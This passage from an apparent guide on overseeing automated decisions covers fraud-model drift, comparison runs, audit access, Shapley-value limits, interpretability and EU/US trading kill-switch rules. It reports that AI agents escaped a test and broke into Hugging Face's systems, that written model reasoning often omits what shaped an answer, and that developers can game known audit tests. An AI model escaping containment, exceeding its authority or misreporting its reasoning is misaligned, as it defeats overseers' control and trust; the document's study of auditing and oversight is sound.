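In finance, monitoring is much harder because the lender has to wait to find out which decisions were right. Engineers call these correct answers labels. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, put the delay for card fraud at one to six months, because customers have to dispute payments and banks have to investigate. Sarig, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, report that in online payment systems a non-payment is typically discovered several weeks or even months later.

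Late labels delay every alarm that depends on them. In the mental-health simulation, a detector with instant labels went off soon after precision began to fall. When labels arrived a week late, it lagged by several steps of about 1.7 days each. When they arrived months or years late, which is realistic for such diagnoses, it did not go off before the simulation ended.

Late labels may also be wrong or missing. Dhama (2026) explains in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* that a fraudulent payment counts as fraud in the training data only after a bank approves it, somebody reports it, and enough time passes for the report to arrive. Even then, the label may be wrong. A declined payment never gets this far, so the labels don't show whether declining it was a mistake. In one of the datasets that Sethi and colleagues used, the bank had declined about half of all payments.

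While a firm waits for labels, it can detect some kinds of drift without them. Solozobov took a public set of about 590,000 card payments, introduced several kinds of drift, and hid the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that needed no labels detected the drift every time the inputs changed. It detected nothing when the inputs stayed the same and only the correct answers changed. No test of the inputs alone could detect that kind of drift, because it leaves no trace in them. Fraudsters can exploit this by making their payments resemble legitimate ones. Solozobov, an independent researcher, created the drift himself, so his perfect score on changed inputs shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work in a bank.

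Evidence from systems in live use is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated their method or tool in live production. Another 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 45 offered no formal evaluation. Most of those 45 were industry sources, mainly the websites of monitoring tools. One company says that over 4,000 teams use its product, but that doesn't show that the product finds faults.

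The tools also concentrate on what is easy to measure. Many of the sources in the review report monitoring changes in inputs or outputs, but only two report monitoring concept drift, the change in correct answers that Solozobov's indicators could not detect. Fifteen sources report late or missing labels. Software does most of the detecting, but people do most of the investigating, and the most common difficulty, reported in 31 sources, is working out which part of the system caused a problem. Nearly as many sources mention unclear responsibilities or missing skills.

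A firm can fill part of this gap by testing its own monitor. The lender could copy last month's records, change the income figure in 100 of them, and count how many of those the monitor flags. This would replace the supposed 95 per cent with a measured figure, at least for the kinds of error that staff thought to introduce.

### Comparison runs

Another way to find suspicious decisions without labels is to give the same inputs to a different model and look at where the two disagree. The comparison model might be simpler, or it might be the version that the firm used before the last update. For the wholesaler, a comparison run could go like this:

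1. The ordering program sends each set of inputs to both its usual model and a short list of readable rules.
2. Only the usual model's quantity becomes an order. The rules run in a separate program without the password for placing orders.
3. The record stores both quantities.
4. Staff review the cases in which the quantities differ by more than, say, 50 crates.

Suppose that in 10,000 restockings the usual model is badly wrong 200 times and the rules 500 times, including 100 cases in which both make the same mistake. The two then differ in 500 cases, 100 where the model is wrong and 400 where the rules are. Staff who review all 500 find 100 of the model's 200 mistakes. Reviewing 500 random cases would find only 10 on average.

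The other 100 mistakes stay hidden because the model and the rules both make them. The two are likely to share mistakes when they are based on the same data. If the sales records understate demand in the weeks when the beer ran out, a model and rules based on those records will both order too little. An earlier version of the same model may share even more of its faults, so it is better for finding what an update changed than for finding old mistakes.

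A comparison run also can't show how the warehouse would have fared under the other model. If the rules would have ordered 300 more crates on Monday, those crates never arrive, so the rules' Tuesday order is based on stock levels that result from the usual model's order. Staff can compare individual decisions, but they can't add up the rules' quantities over a month to find what the rules would have bought.

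Large payment processors commonly run a new model alongside the old one before they switch, according to Solozobov. Sethi and colleagues, who work at Mastercard, trained a comparison model to predict a live fraud model's mistakes. They trained the fraud model on two months of data and the comparison model on the next month's data, for which the fraud model's mistakes were already known. They followed both models for six months on two datasets, one of card payments and one of card accounts.

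On the payments data, the number of legitimate payments that the fraud model flagged rose by 201 per cent. The comparison model estimated a rise of 170 per cent without using any labels from those months. It triggered an alert in the fourth month, while four standard methods did so in the fifth or sixth. It was much less reliable on individual payments. When it predicted a mistake, it was right 66 per cent of the time, and it found 64 per cent of the mistakes. A bank could use it to decide when to investigate the fraud model, but not to determine which customers' payments were wrongly flagged.

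A month's warning could save a lot of money, but this is one company's result on its own private data. The timing also depends on the alarm thresholds that the researchers set for each method. Their estimates of how much fraud the model caught were less accurate. The share of fraudulent value that it caught fell by 56 per cent on the payments data, where they estimated 34 per cent, and by 32 per cent on the accounts data, where they estimated 51 per cent. The printed formula for this estimate divides by the total value of actual fraud, which a bank would not yet know.

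### What an outside auditor needs to see

The lender's own staff can sample its records and run comparison models whenever they like. An outside auditor may only be able to send in test applications and read the answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and his co-authors argue that this isn't enough. There are too many possible inputs to try, the auditor's choice of tests shapes what she finds, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers to them without repairing the fault. She also can't test the parts of the system separately, so she can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Most importantly, she can prove that a failure exists by finding one bad answer, but she can't rule out failures however many good answers she gets.

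The paper distinguishes this black-box access from three other kinds. With grey-box access, the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. With white-box access, she sees everything inside the model and can retrain it. Seeing the internals lets her calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure, which is much more efficient than guessing. Retraining on a few examples can also bring out harmful abilities that the developer had only suppressed. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documents and results of internal tests, and helps the auditor decide where to look.

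The paper illustrates the value of looking inside with a chatbot that may flatter users by echoing their politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of its answers. An auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers to a user's politics if nobody could tell from its internal values whether the user had said she was conservative or liberal. The same test might help with the bank that must not count ethnicity, but it gives a clear result only when the information can't be found. Even if an auditor can recover ethnicity from the loan model's internal values, the model may not use it.

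Developers have resisted such access. The paper notes that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Google had a point about source code alone, since the code around a learned model reveals little of its behaviour. But Casper and his co-authors also ask for the weights, the data and the documents.

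A stronger objection is that auditors might leak trade secrets. The paper cites precedents for protecting them, such as nuclear inspectors working on site and financial auditors signing confidentiality agreements. Developers could also let auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, though the paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make such a service both flexible and secure. The paper describes white-box and outside-the-box access as "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit.

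In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was. They found that the value of access depended on the task.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, as an auditor of the bank's approval rates might. With a reasonably large auditor, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

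In another task, auditors tried to catch a developer who cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, seeing the model's raw score raised their performance by 0.08 on average, and seeing all its internal layers raised it by roughly another 0.1. An auditor of a lender might also detect such cheating by collecting the letters that real applicants received and comparing them with the lender's answers.

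In the last task, auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. On the same scale, auditors who had 3,000 transcripts but could not see inside the models scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 of auditors who had 100 transcripts and could see one layer. Auditors who had 3,000 transcripts and could see one layer scored 0.98. But when auditors with full access met kinds of lie they had not trained on, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and seeing more of a model's internals sometimes made detection worse.

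These results support Casper and his co-authors on audits for deception, but not on every kind of audit. A regulator who wants to compare approval rates should probably ask for more decisions before pressing for access to the weights. But the first two tasks used very small models, and Goyal and colleagues point out that other methods might get more out of the same access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers still decide what access outsiders get to the most advanced systems, and often limit it to queries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of access that developers could grant for tests of dangerous abilities, including access to versions of a model that don't refuse requests.

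A firm that buys its model from a provider has an intermediate level of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also calls this grey-box access, but uses the term in a different sense. The firm has the logs, prompts and record of the system's actions, but not the weights or training data. It can do all the sampling and comparison described here, but needs the provider's help to look inside the model.

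After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Some developers now favour embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Anthropic has announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Embedded evaluators can see far more than an auditor who only sends queries, but they are less independent.

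## Explaining a flagged transaction

Once staff have confirmed that an alert is real, somebody has to find out why the transaction happened. It makes sense to start with the cheapest evidence:

1. Replay the decision from its execution record.
2. Change one input at a time and run the model again.
3. Run earlier versions of the system on the same input.
4. Look inside the model.

The order for 1,300 crates of beer cost 11,700 euros and exceeded the wholesaler's limit. When the investigator replays the decision with the recorded weights and inputs, the result is again 1,300 crates. She now knows that the model produces this quantity from these inputs, but not why. If the replay had returned 700 crates, she would have had to repair the record first, because the later steps would otherwise examine a decision the system never made.

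Next she changes the inputs. A different stock level doesn't change the order, but lowering the forecast from 34 degrees to 32 reduces it to 1,100 crates, or 9,900 euros. She can now say that the order would have stayed within the limit if the forecast had been two degrees lower. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened under different conditions. She can make it without interpreting the weights, because it only compares two runs of the same program.

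Changing one input at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a recent default or an income below 20,000 euros, and an applicant has both. If the investigator changes only one, the model still refuses, so neither seems to matter. She has to change them together. She also has to avoid impossible inputs, such as lower sales on every day of the week but an unchanged weekly average. A language model's answer may vary between identical runs, so she needs perhaps 20 runs for each version of the input.

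Running earlier versions on the same input shows whether an update introduced the behaviour. Someone may have retrained the beer model just before the heatwave, or the model may be unchanged and the forecast may be hotter than any week in its training data. If the old weights return 700 crates, the retraining caused the increase. If they also return 1,300, going back to them won't help. When the weights and the code changed on the same day, she should swap them separately to see which change matters.

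These three steps explain the beer order well enough for most purposes. Looking inside the model takes far more work and gives less certain results, so it comes last.

### Shapley values

A loan model may have hundreds of inputs, and a bank may want to summarise the effect of each in a single number. Attribution methods produce such numbers. The best-known ones use Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a team's earnings among its members.

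The calculation starts from a baseline input used for comparison. It switches the inputs one by one from their baseline to their actual values and measures how much the output changes each time. It repeats this for every possible order of switching and averages the results.

The two-input network orders four pallets if stock is short or there is a discount, but none if both are true. Suppose both are true, and the baseline is a day when neither is.

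| Order of switching | Change due to shortage | Change due to discount |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage first | 0 to 4: +4 | 4 to 0: −4 |
| Discount first | 4 to 0: −4 | 0 to 4: +4 |
| **Average** | **0** | **0** |

Each input receives (4 − 4)/2 = 0, though the result depends on both. The arithmetic is right. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the actual and baseline outputs, and here both outputs are zero. But a manager seeing two zeros could easily conclude that neither the shortage nor the discount had anything to do with the missing order.

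The counterfactual "without the discount, it would have ordered 4 pallets" is more informative. She can check it with one run, and it exposes the odd rule. The program would also have ordered 4 pallets without the shortage, but that statement is less useful. This is because nobody at a warehouse expects a discount to cancel an order for beer that is running out, though recognizing that takes knowledge of the business.

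Shapley values also change with the baseline:

| Baseline | Shortage | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Shortage only | 0 | −4 |
| Discount only | −4 | 0 |
| Average of all four cases | −1 | −1 |

All four rows are correct answers to different questions, so a Shapley value means little unless its baseline is stated. SHAP, the most popular software for these calculations, normally uses a sample of the training data as the baseline, which is similar to the last row.

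Scores measured against an average baseline can also mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an input that matters to a decision can score exactly zero, while another that doesn't matter gets a nonzero score. In an invented example of the second problem, a lender approves everyone who owns a home, and approves everyone else unless they already have a loan. An applicant has both a home and a loan. Her home guarantees approval, so the loan is irrelevant. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average approval rate is 3/4. Fixing her loan status before her home ownership lowers the average to 1/2, and fixing it afterward changes nothing, so the loan scores (−1/4 + 0)/2 = −1/8. The home scores +3/8.

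If she saw these scores, she might pay off her loan to improve her chances, which would achieve nothing. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can even outrank a relevant one. The applicant wanted to know about her own case, and the loan's score at best reflects how loans affect applicants in general.

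### How far the scores can mislead

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show that these examples reflect a general problem. They consider all attribution methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference from the baseline, and an input that doesn't interact with the others must get the score it would get by itself. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

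Suppose someone uses such a score to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower a model's output. By the theorem, if her method is right at least 90 per cent of the time for every model where the output rises, it is right at most about 10 per cent of the time for some models where the output falls. She could do as well by ignoring the score and guessing "rises" nine times out of ten. The theorem covers any class of models flexible enough to include certain simple bent lines, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

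However, the score depends on what the model does far from the case being explained. The beer model orders 300 crates at any temperature up to 24 degrees and 1,300 at 34. If the forecast is 20 degrees and the baseline is 34, the temperature's score is 300 − 1,300 = −1,000 crates. Yet a forecast one degree higher or lower would not change the order.

This is a worst-case result and might not hold for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of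 the tables, but not on the images, and nobody could have known beforehand where they would work.

Running the model many times with changed inputs does work. In one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of the models that are sensitive to a small change, without false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the input. The wholesaler's model could complete that many runs in a moment, but with a large language model they would be expensive for one disputed payment.

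### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, a lender who refuses an application must state the principal reasons, and the regulations discourage giving more than four. If the decision came from a model with hundreds of inputs, software has to pick those reasons. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested how well software does this. Stanford researchers and the non-profit FinRegLab collaborated on the study, whose funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth.

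The researchers trained models on American credit records and selected 3,000 applicants with a predicted chance of default above 10 per cent, whom they treated as refused. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools then named four inputs behind each refusal. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with similar values for the four named inputs. If those inputs account for the refusal, the model should usually refuse the other applicant too. In the second, they improved the four inputs and counted how many refusals turned into approvals.

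| How the tool chose four inputs | Similar applicants accepted (complex models) | Refusals overturned (complex models) | Similar applicants accepted (simple model) | Refusals overturned (simple model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

LIME explains a decision by fitting a weighted sum to the model's outputs near that case. It worked reasonably well for the simple model, a logistic regression, but on the complex ones it was hardly better than choosing inputs at random. SHAP's results depended on how people used it. Some tools picked the inputs with the largest scores, whether they raised or lowered the risk. Such a tool could list an applicant's long credit history as a reason for refusing her even though it counted strongly in her favour. The worst of these tools let through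 24 per cent of similar applicants.

This result is compatible with that of Bilodeau and colleagues, who found SHAP close to useless for a different task. They asked which way the output would move if one input changed slightly, whereas Blattner and colleagues asked whether four named inputs mattered more than four random ones.

For the complex models, changing the four inputs identified by even the best tool overturned only 15 per cent of refusals. These models use several hundred inputs, each of which counts for little, and many applicants were far from the threshold. A refusal letter can therefore list four inputs that counted against an applicant without telling her how to get the loan. In a separate task, companies looked for changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For the complex models, this often took many changes or impractically large ones.

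The better tools sometimes named different inputs for the same refusal. One might pick mortgage payments 30 days late, while another might pick payments 60 days late. Most of this disagreement disappeared when the researchers allowed for related inputs, for example by treating both as "mortgage delinquency".

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of a model's inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when retraining can shift the model's reliance between closely related inputs. Suppose two models predict equally well, one using only the 30-day figure and the other only the 60-day figure, which nearly always move together. Retraining might produce either model. A ranking that is accurate for each model will flip when one replaces the other, and a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of them. Only declaring a tie avoids both problems,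 and that leaves the ranking incomplete. A bank that has kept the weights behind a particular refusal can give up stability and describe that one model accurately. If it wants reasons that survive the next update, it should group the related inputs.

Blattner told Stanford's business school that the results left the team "cautiously optimistic". She also warned lenders against picking a tool off the shelf and hoping it works, according to Gilson (2022) in *Trust but Verify*. The table supports both remarks, though the researchers could not check whether any tool had found the most important inputs.

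### Whether an approximate explanation is worth having

Rudin's objection applies whichever explanation tool is used. She argues that if an explanation matched the model completely, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

This argument is convincing for a simple formula meant to stand in for the whole model, but less so for an explanation of a single decision. "Without the discount, it would have ordered 4 pallets" is much shorter than the two-input network and leaves a lot out, but it is exactly true of the network.

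Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) go further and defend explanations that are inaccurate. They point out that we rely on human experts even though experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and that scientific models are useful despite being literally false. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the software highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

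The evidence is mixed, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge. Some explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained models. People have trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones, and in one study, teams of people and software performed worse with explanations than without them. Hatherley and colleagues suggest remedies such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the computer's.

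Their defence suits a doctor deciding whether to follow a recommendation better than it suits someone investigating a bad transaction. The doctor benefits if the highlighting makes her look again at the right part of the X-ray, even if it misrepresents the calculation. The investigator wants to prevent the next bad order, and an explanation that names the wrong cause will lead her to fix the wrong thing. An example from Hatherley and colleagues applies here. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget when he is really worried about his own job. A tight budget may be a good justification for the rejection, but finding more money won't change his mind.

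### Looking inside the model

If changing the inputs doesn't explain a decision, researchers can try changing the model's internal steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Each of the model's own units helps represent many concepts, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. It used 30 million "features", which more often stand for a single recognisable concept. For each prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. The traces described the substitute and may not have matched the original model, so the researchers checked them by suppressing or adding features in the original.

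When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test a counterfactual about this internal step, they replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Such experiments could help an auditor who finds that a loan model's internal values reveal an applicant's ethnicity but can't tell whether the model uses that information. If changing those values changes the decision, the model is using them.

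In the best-known part, the study of addition, the model followed two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The features for 6 + 9 were also active when the model worked out the year in a journal citation from the volume number. When the researchers replaced them with the features for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

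Other models add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating this helix, much like turning the hand of a clock. An investigator who knows how one model calculates a total can't assume that its replacement uses the same method.

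Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues presented a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The researchers call these concepts the J-space, and Anthropic reports that they affect the results of some tasks. For example, once "France" is present, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. But the model does most things without the J-space, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. When the researchers blocked it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities.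 Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the technique isn't limited to Anthropic's systems.

None of these demonstrations explains a real transaction. The closest is a medical example from 2025. Claude read a short description of a pregnant patient and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the description never named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead. This is a useful explanation of the recommendation, but the case was a textbook one described in a few lines, while an agent that pays the wrong supplier may have read hundreds of emails first.

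### A model's account of its own reasons

Asking the model for its reasons would be much easier. Lindsey and colleagues tried this after the model had done the addition. The reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The internal features showed the same two paths as before, with no sign of the school method.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" explains that the model it studied learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. The model's training text contains many explanations by people who carried the 1, so it can produce a convincing one however it calculated the answer. Its answer to 36 + 59 was 95, which is correct, so nothing in the reply would have made a reader suspicious.

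Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning usually didn't mention it. Such reasoning can still help an investigator, because it may mention a cause she hadn't considered, but it can't rule out other causes.

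An investigator can test a stated reason the same way as any other suspected cause. Suppose a purchasing agent writes that it chose a brewery because its price was the lowest. The investigator replays the decision 20 times with the recorded quotes and 20 times with that brewery's price raised above the others. If the agent switches to a cheaper supplier when the price is raised, the price mattered, though something else may have mattered too. If the agent still picks the brewery nearly every time, the price did not determine the choice. She might then notice that the brewery comes first on the list and try moving it.

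### The auditor's explanation

Auditors also face the black-box problem in their own tools, when a model flags payments as suspicious and a client asks why. *Black Box Blues* (2026), published by CCAB, an umbrella group for accountancy bodies, describes a podcast scenario in which a client's finance chief asks this question. The audit manager can only answer, "The AI identified them as anomalous." One of the podcast's AI hosts objects that this is "just saying the same thing again".

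The manager could explain the flag better without examining the model's internals. For example, if the software gives a payment of 9,400 euros a score of 0.91 and flags anything above 0.80, she could run it again on altered copies of the payment.

| Change to the payment | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| The supplier's usual amount, 6,000 euros | 0.88 |
| Tuesday morning instead of Sunday night | 0.85 |
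| Both of these changes | 0.82 |
| The supplier's previous bank account | 0.35 |

She can now tell the finance chief that the software flagged the payment because it went to a bank account the supplier had registered the day before. If the payment had gone to the old account, its score would have been 0.35, well below the threshold. With the new account, the software would have flagged the payment even if the amount and time had been normal.

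That explains the flag, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the payment. To find out, she has to call the supplier about the new account, using a number from an old contract rather than from the message that announced the change. If the supplier confirms the account, the payment may be fine, though flagging it was still sensible. If the supplier has never heard of the account, that is much better evidence of fraud than the score.

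Explaining a flag also gives her no information about the payments the software passed. In the podcast's scenario, junior auditors have begun to look only at what the software flags. CCAB recommends combining the software's results with traditional testing.

Some vendors may not let an auditor rerun their software on altered versions of a flagged payment. In that case, she can't say why the software flagged it, and she should tell the client so. She can still defend her own conclusion about the payment using the invoice, the approval and the supplier's reply.

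## Stopping, correcting and answering for a divergent transaction

An investigator may need days to explain a bad order, and the program can place many more in that time. The wholesaler therefore has to act before she knows the cause.

Suppose the program orders 1,300 crates of beer for 11,700 euros at nine o'clock on a hot June morning. Her monitor raises an alarm but can't block the order. The program will restock another product every half hour. Cancelling the beer is free until the brewery loads the lorry at noon, and costs 15 per cent after that. The warehouse can sell at most 900 of the crates before the beer spoils.

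### From the alarm to the restart

The most detailed legal model for her response is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, not to drinks wholesalers, but she can adapt its rules.

She first has to block the order or stop the program. Written code can block a single order with nobody present, and the regulation requires firms to automatically limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If no check catches the order, a person has to decide whether to stop the program. The warehouse manager on duty should be able to do this without asking anyone, because stopping needlessly for half an hour costs the wholesaler almost nothing, while waiting for permission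 may mean another bad order.

Delay costs far more in trading, where Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted orders cost it roughly 10 million dollars a minute. The regulation requires real-time alerts within five seconds, but at Knight's rate an algorithm makes about 7,400 trades in that time, so automatic limits have to prevent most of the damage. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor it. An earlier text from the European Commission (2016) could be read as accepting monitoring by either one. The final wording is better because a trader has reasons to hope that an alarm is false.

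Stopping the program doesn't withdraw the orders it has already sent. Investment firms must therefore have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that they can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. The wholesaler's manager can cancel by phoning the brewery as soon as she sees that the order is over the limit. Before noon, she can replace it with an order for 900 crates at no cost. At half past twelve, cancelling costs 1,755 euros. If she does nothing, 400 crates spoil, which costs 3,600 euros.

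Someone then has to preserve the records before anyone repairs the program. The investigator should choose what to keep, and her own work should not be under suspicion. She needs copies of the execution record, the code, the weights file and the brewery's list of orders. Evidence can be lost if she waits, because restarting a program clears its memory and an outside provider may replace the model. Investment firms must also record every material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it. Their surveillance systems must be able to replay orders and transactions, which means reconstructing what happened in the market rather than rerunning a model's decision.

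A kill function can't undo a completed trade. The firm can ask the other party to reverse it or make a new transaction that offsets it. If the brewery has delivered all 1,300 crates, the wholesaler might sell the 400 surplus ones to another warehouse at 7 euros each and lose 800 euros instead of 3,600. Somebody with authority to spend money should decide this, because the sale has risks of its own. The beer gets harder to sell with each day's delay, and a trading firm with unwanted shares is exposed to every movement in their price. Some harm can't be offset. A bank that wrongly refused a mortgage can approve it a month later, but by then somebody else may have bought the house.

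The firm should first notify the supplier and the bank, which may still be able to stop a delivery or a payment, and then any customers who lost out. One named person should send these messages to keep them consistent. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm must also report a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The firm will rarely know the cause by then, so the first report should give the known facts and leave the explanation for later.

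The wholesaler should write down the conditions for a restart before anything goes wrong, because during a stoppage everyone wants to reopen. Hers might be:

- Staff have found the cause or taken the suspect part out of use.
- The corrected code blocks the bad order when a programmer replays it from the record.
- The wholesaler's list of open orders matches each supplier's.
- Someone other than the programmer who made the repair approves the restart.
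- For the first week, the limit is 5,000 euros instead of 10,000.

The EU's trading rules contain similar conditions. A person designated by senior management must authorise a substantial update, and the firm must test it away from its live systems and set limits on orders and positions before deployment. With a learned model, the first condition may be impossible to meet in full, because the reason it chose 1,300 crates may never be found. The wholesaler can still restart if she puts a sound price check around the model or replaces it with a readable rule. If she waited for a complete explanation, she would lose the sales of a hot week in June.

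### When stopping does harm

Stopping a trading program can leave a firm at greater risk than letting it finish. Suppose a program buys shares for a million euros and hedges them by selling futures of the same value, which gain money for the seller when the market falls. Someone uses the kill function when the program has bought all the shares but sold only 400,000 euros of futures. The function cancels the unexecuted futures orders and leaves the shares. If the market then falls by 3 per cent, the firm loses 30,000 euros on the shares and gains 12,000 on the futures, a net loss of 18,000 euros. With the completed hedge, it would have lost almost nothing.

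The European Commission therefore requires firms to be able to shut down a trading system without creating disorderly market conditions, and to have other means of managing outstanding orders and positions. They must also be able to calculate their exposure in real time, so that whoever stops the system can see what would be left unprotected. A trading firm can add an intermediate setting that rejects orders that would increase its exposure but allows those that would reduce it. This would have let the program finish selling its futures. The setting relies on the exposure calculation, however, so if the firm's record of its own positions is wrong, a full stop may be the lesser risk.

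Stopping a program can also cause divergences. If an order must follow each approval within 24 hours, a program that stays off for two days will miss that deadline for approvals given on the first day. Whoever stops the program needs someone who can place orders by hand and has done so recently enough to remember how.

### Trading rules and guidance on AI

According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, covers American brokers with direct access to an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that provide this access to customers. They must maintain controls reasonably designed to limit their financial exposure. The rule concentrates on stopping bad orders before they reach the market, and doesn't prescribe a kill function or a time limit for alerts. The chief executive must certify the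 controls each year. FINRA, which supervises American brokers under the SEC, describes periodic testing as the basis for that certification in its *Market Access Rule*.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, covered AI agents for the first time, as Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes. Its chapter on them, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that agents may act beyond the authority their user intended, that complicated multi-step reasoning is hard to audit, and that a badly designed reward can lead an agent to harm investors. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions, where to require human approval and how to restrict what agents can do. These suggestions are not new rules, but FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a broker can't excuse a failure of supervision by saying that an agent placed the order.

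The EU's trading regulation doesn't mention AI either, but in February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing for national supervisors that does. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* explains that the briefing isn't binding, but that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. A firm can't easily avoid the rules by adding a human to the process. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines even one parameter of the order, unless it does so only to route the order or process it after the trade.

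IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes it as non-binding and lists record-keeping and reporting among its four main areas. A bulletin on Mondaq sets out the toolkit's four levels of human involvement:

| Level | What the system can do |
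|---|---|
| Human in control | Recommend only; a person decides whether to use the recommendation |
| Human in the loop | Act if a person approves |
| Human on the loop | Act unless a person disapproves |
| Human out of the loop | Act without human involvement |

One program can fall under two of these levels. The wholesaler's staff approve the product and the supplier, so they are in the loop for those, but nobody approves the quantity. On-the-loop oversight protects the wholesaler only if somebody can object before the brewery loads the lorry. The bulletin also quotes IOSCO's warning that human overseers may rely too heavily on AI, which makes approval at any level a weaker safeguard than it appears.

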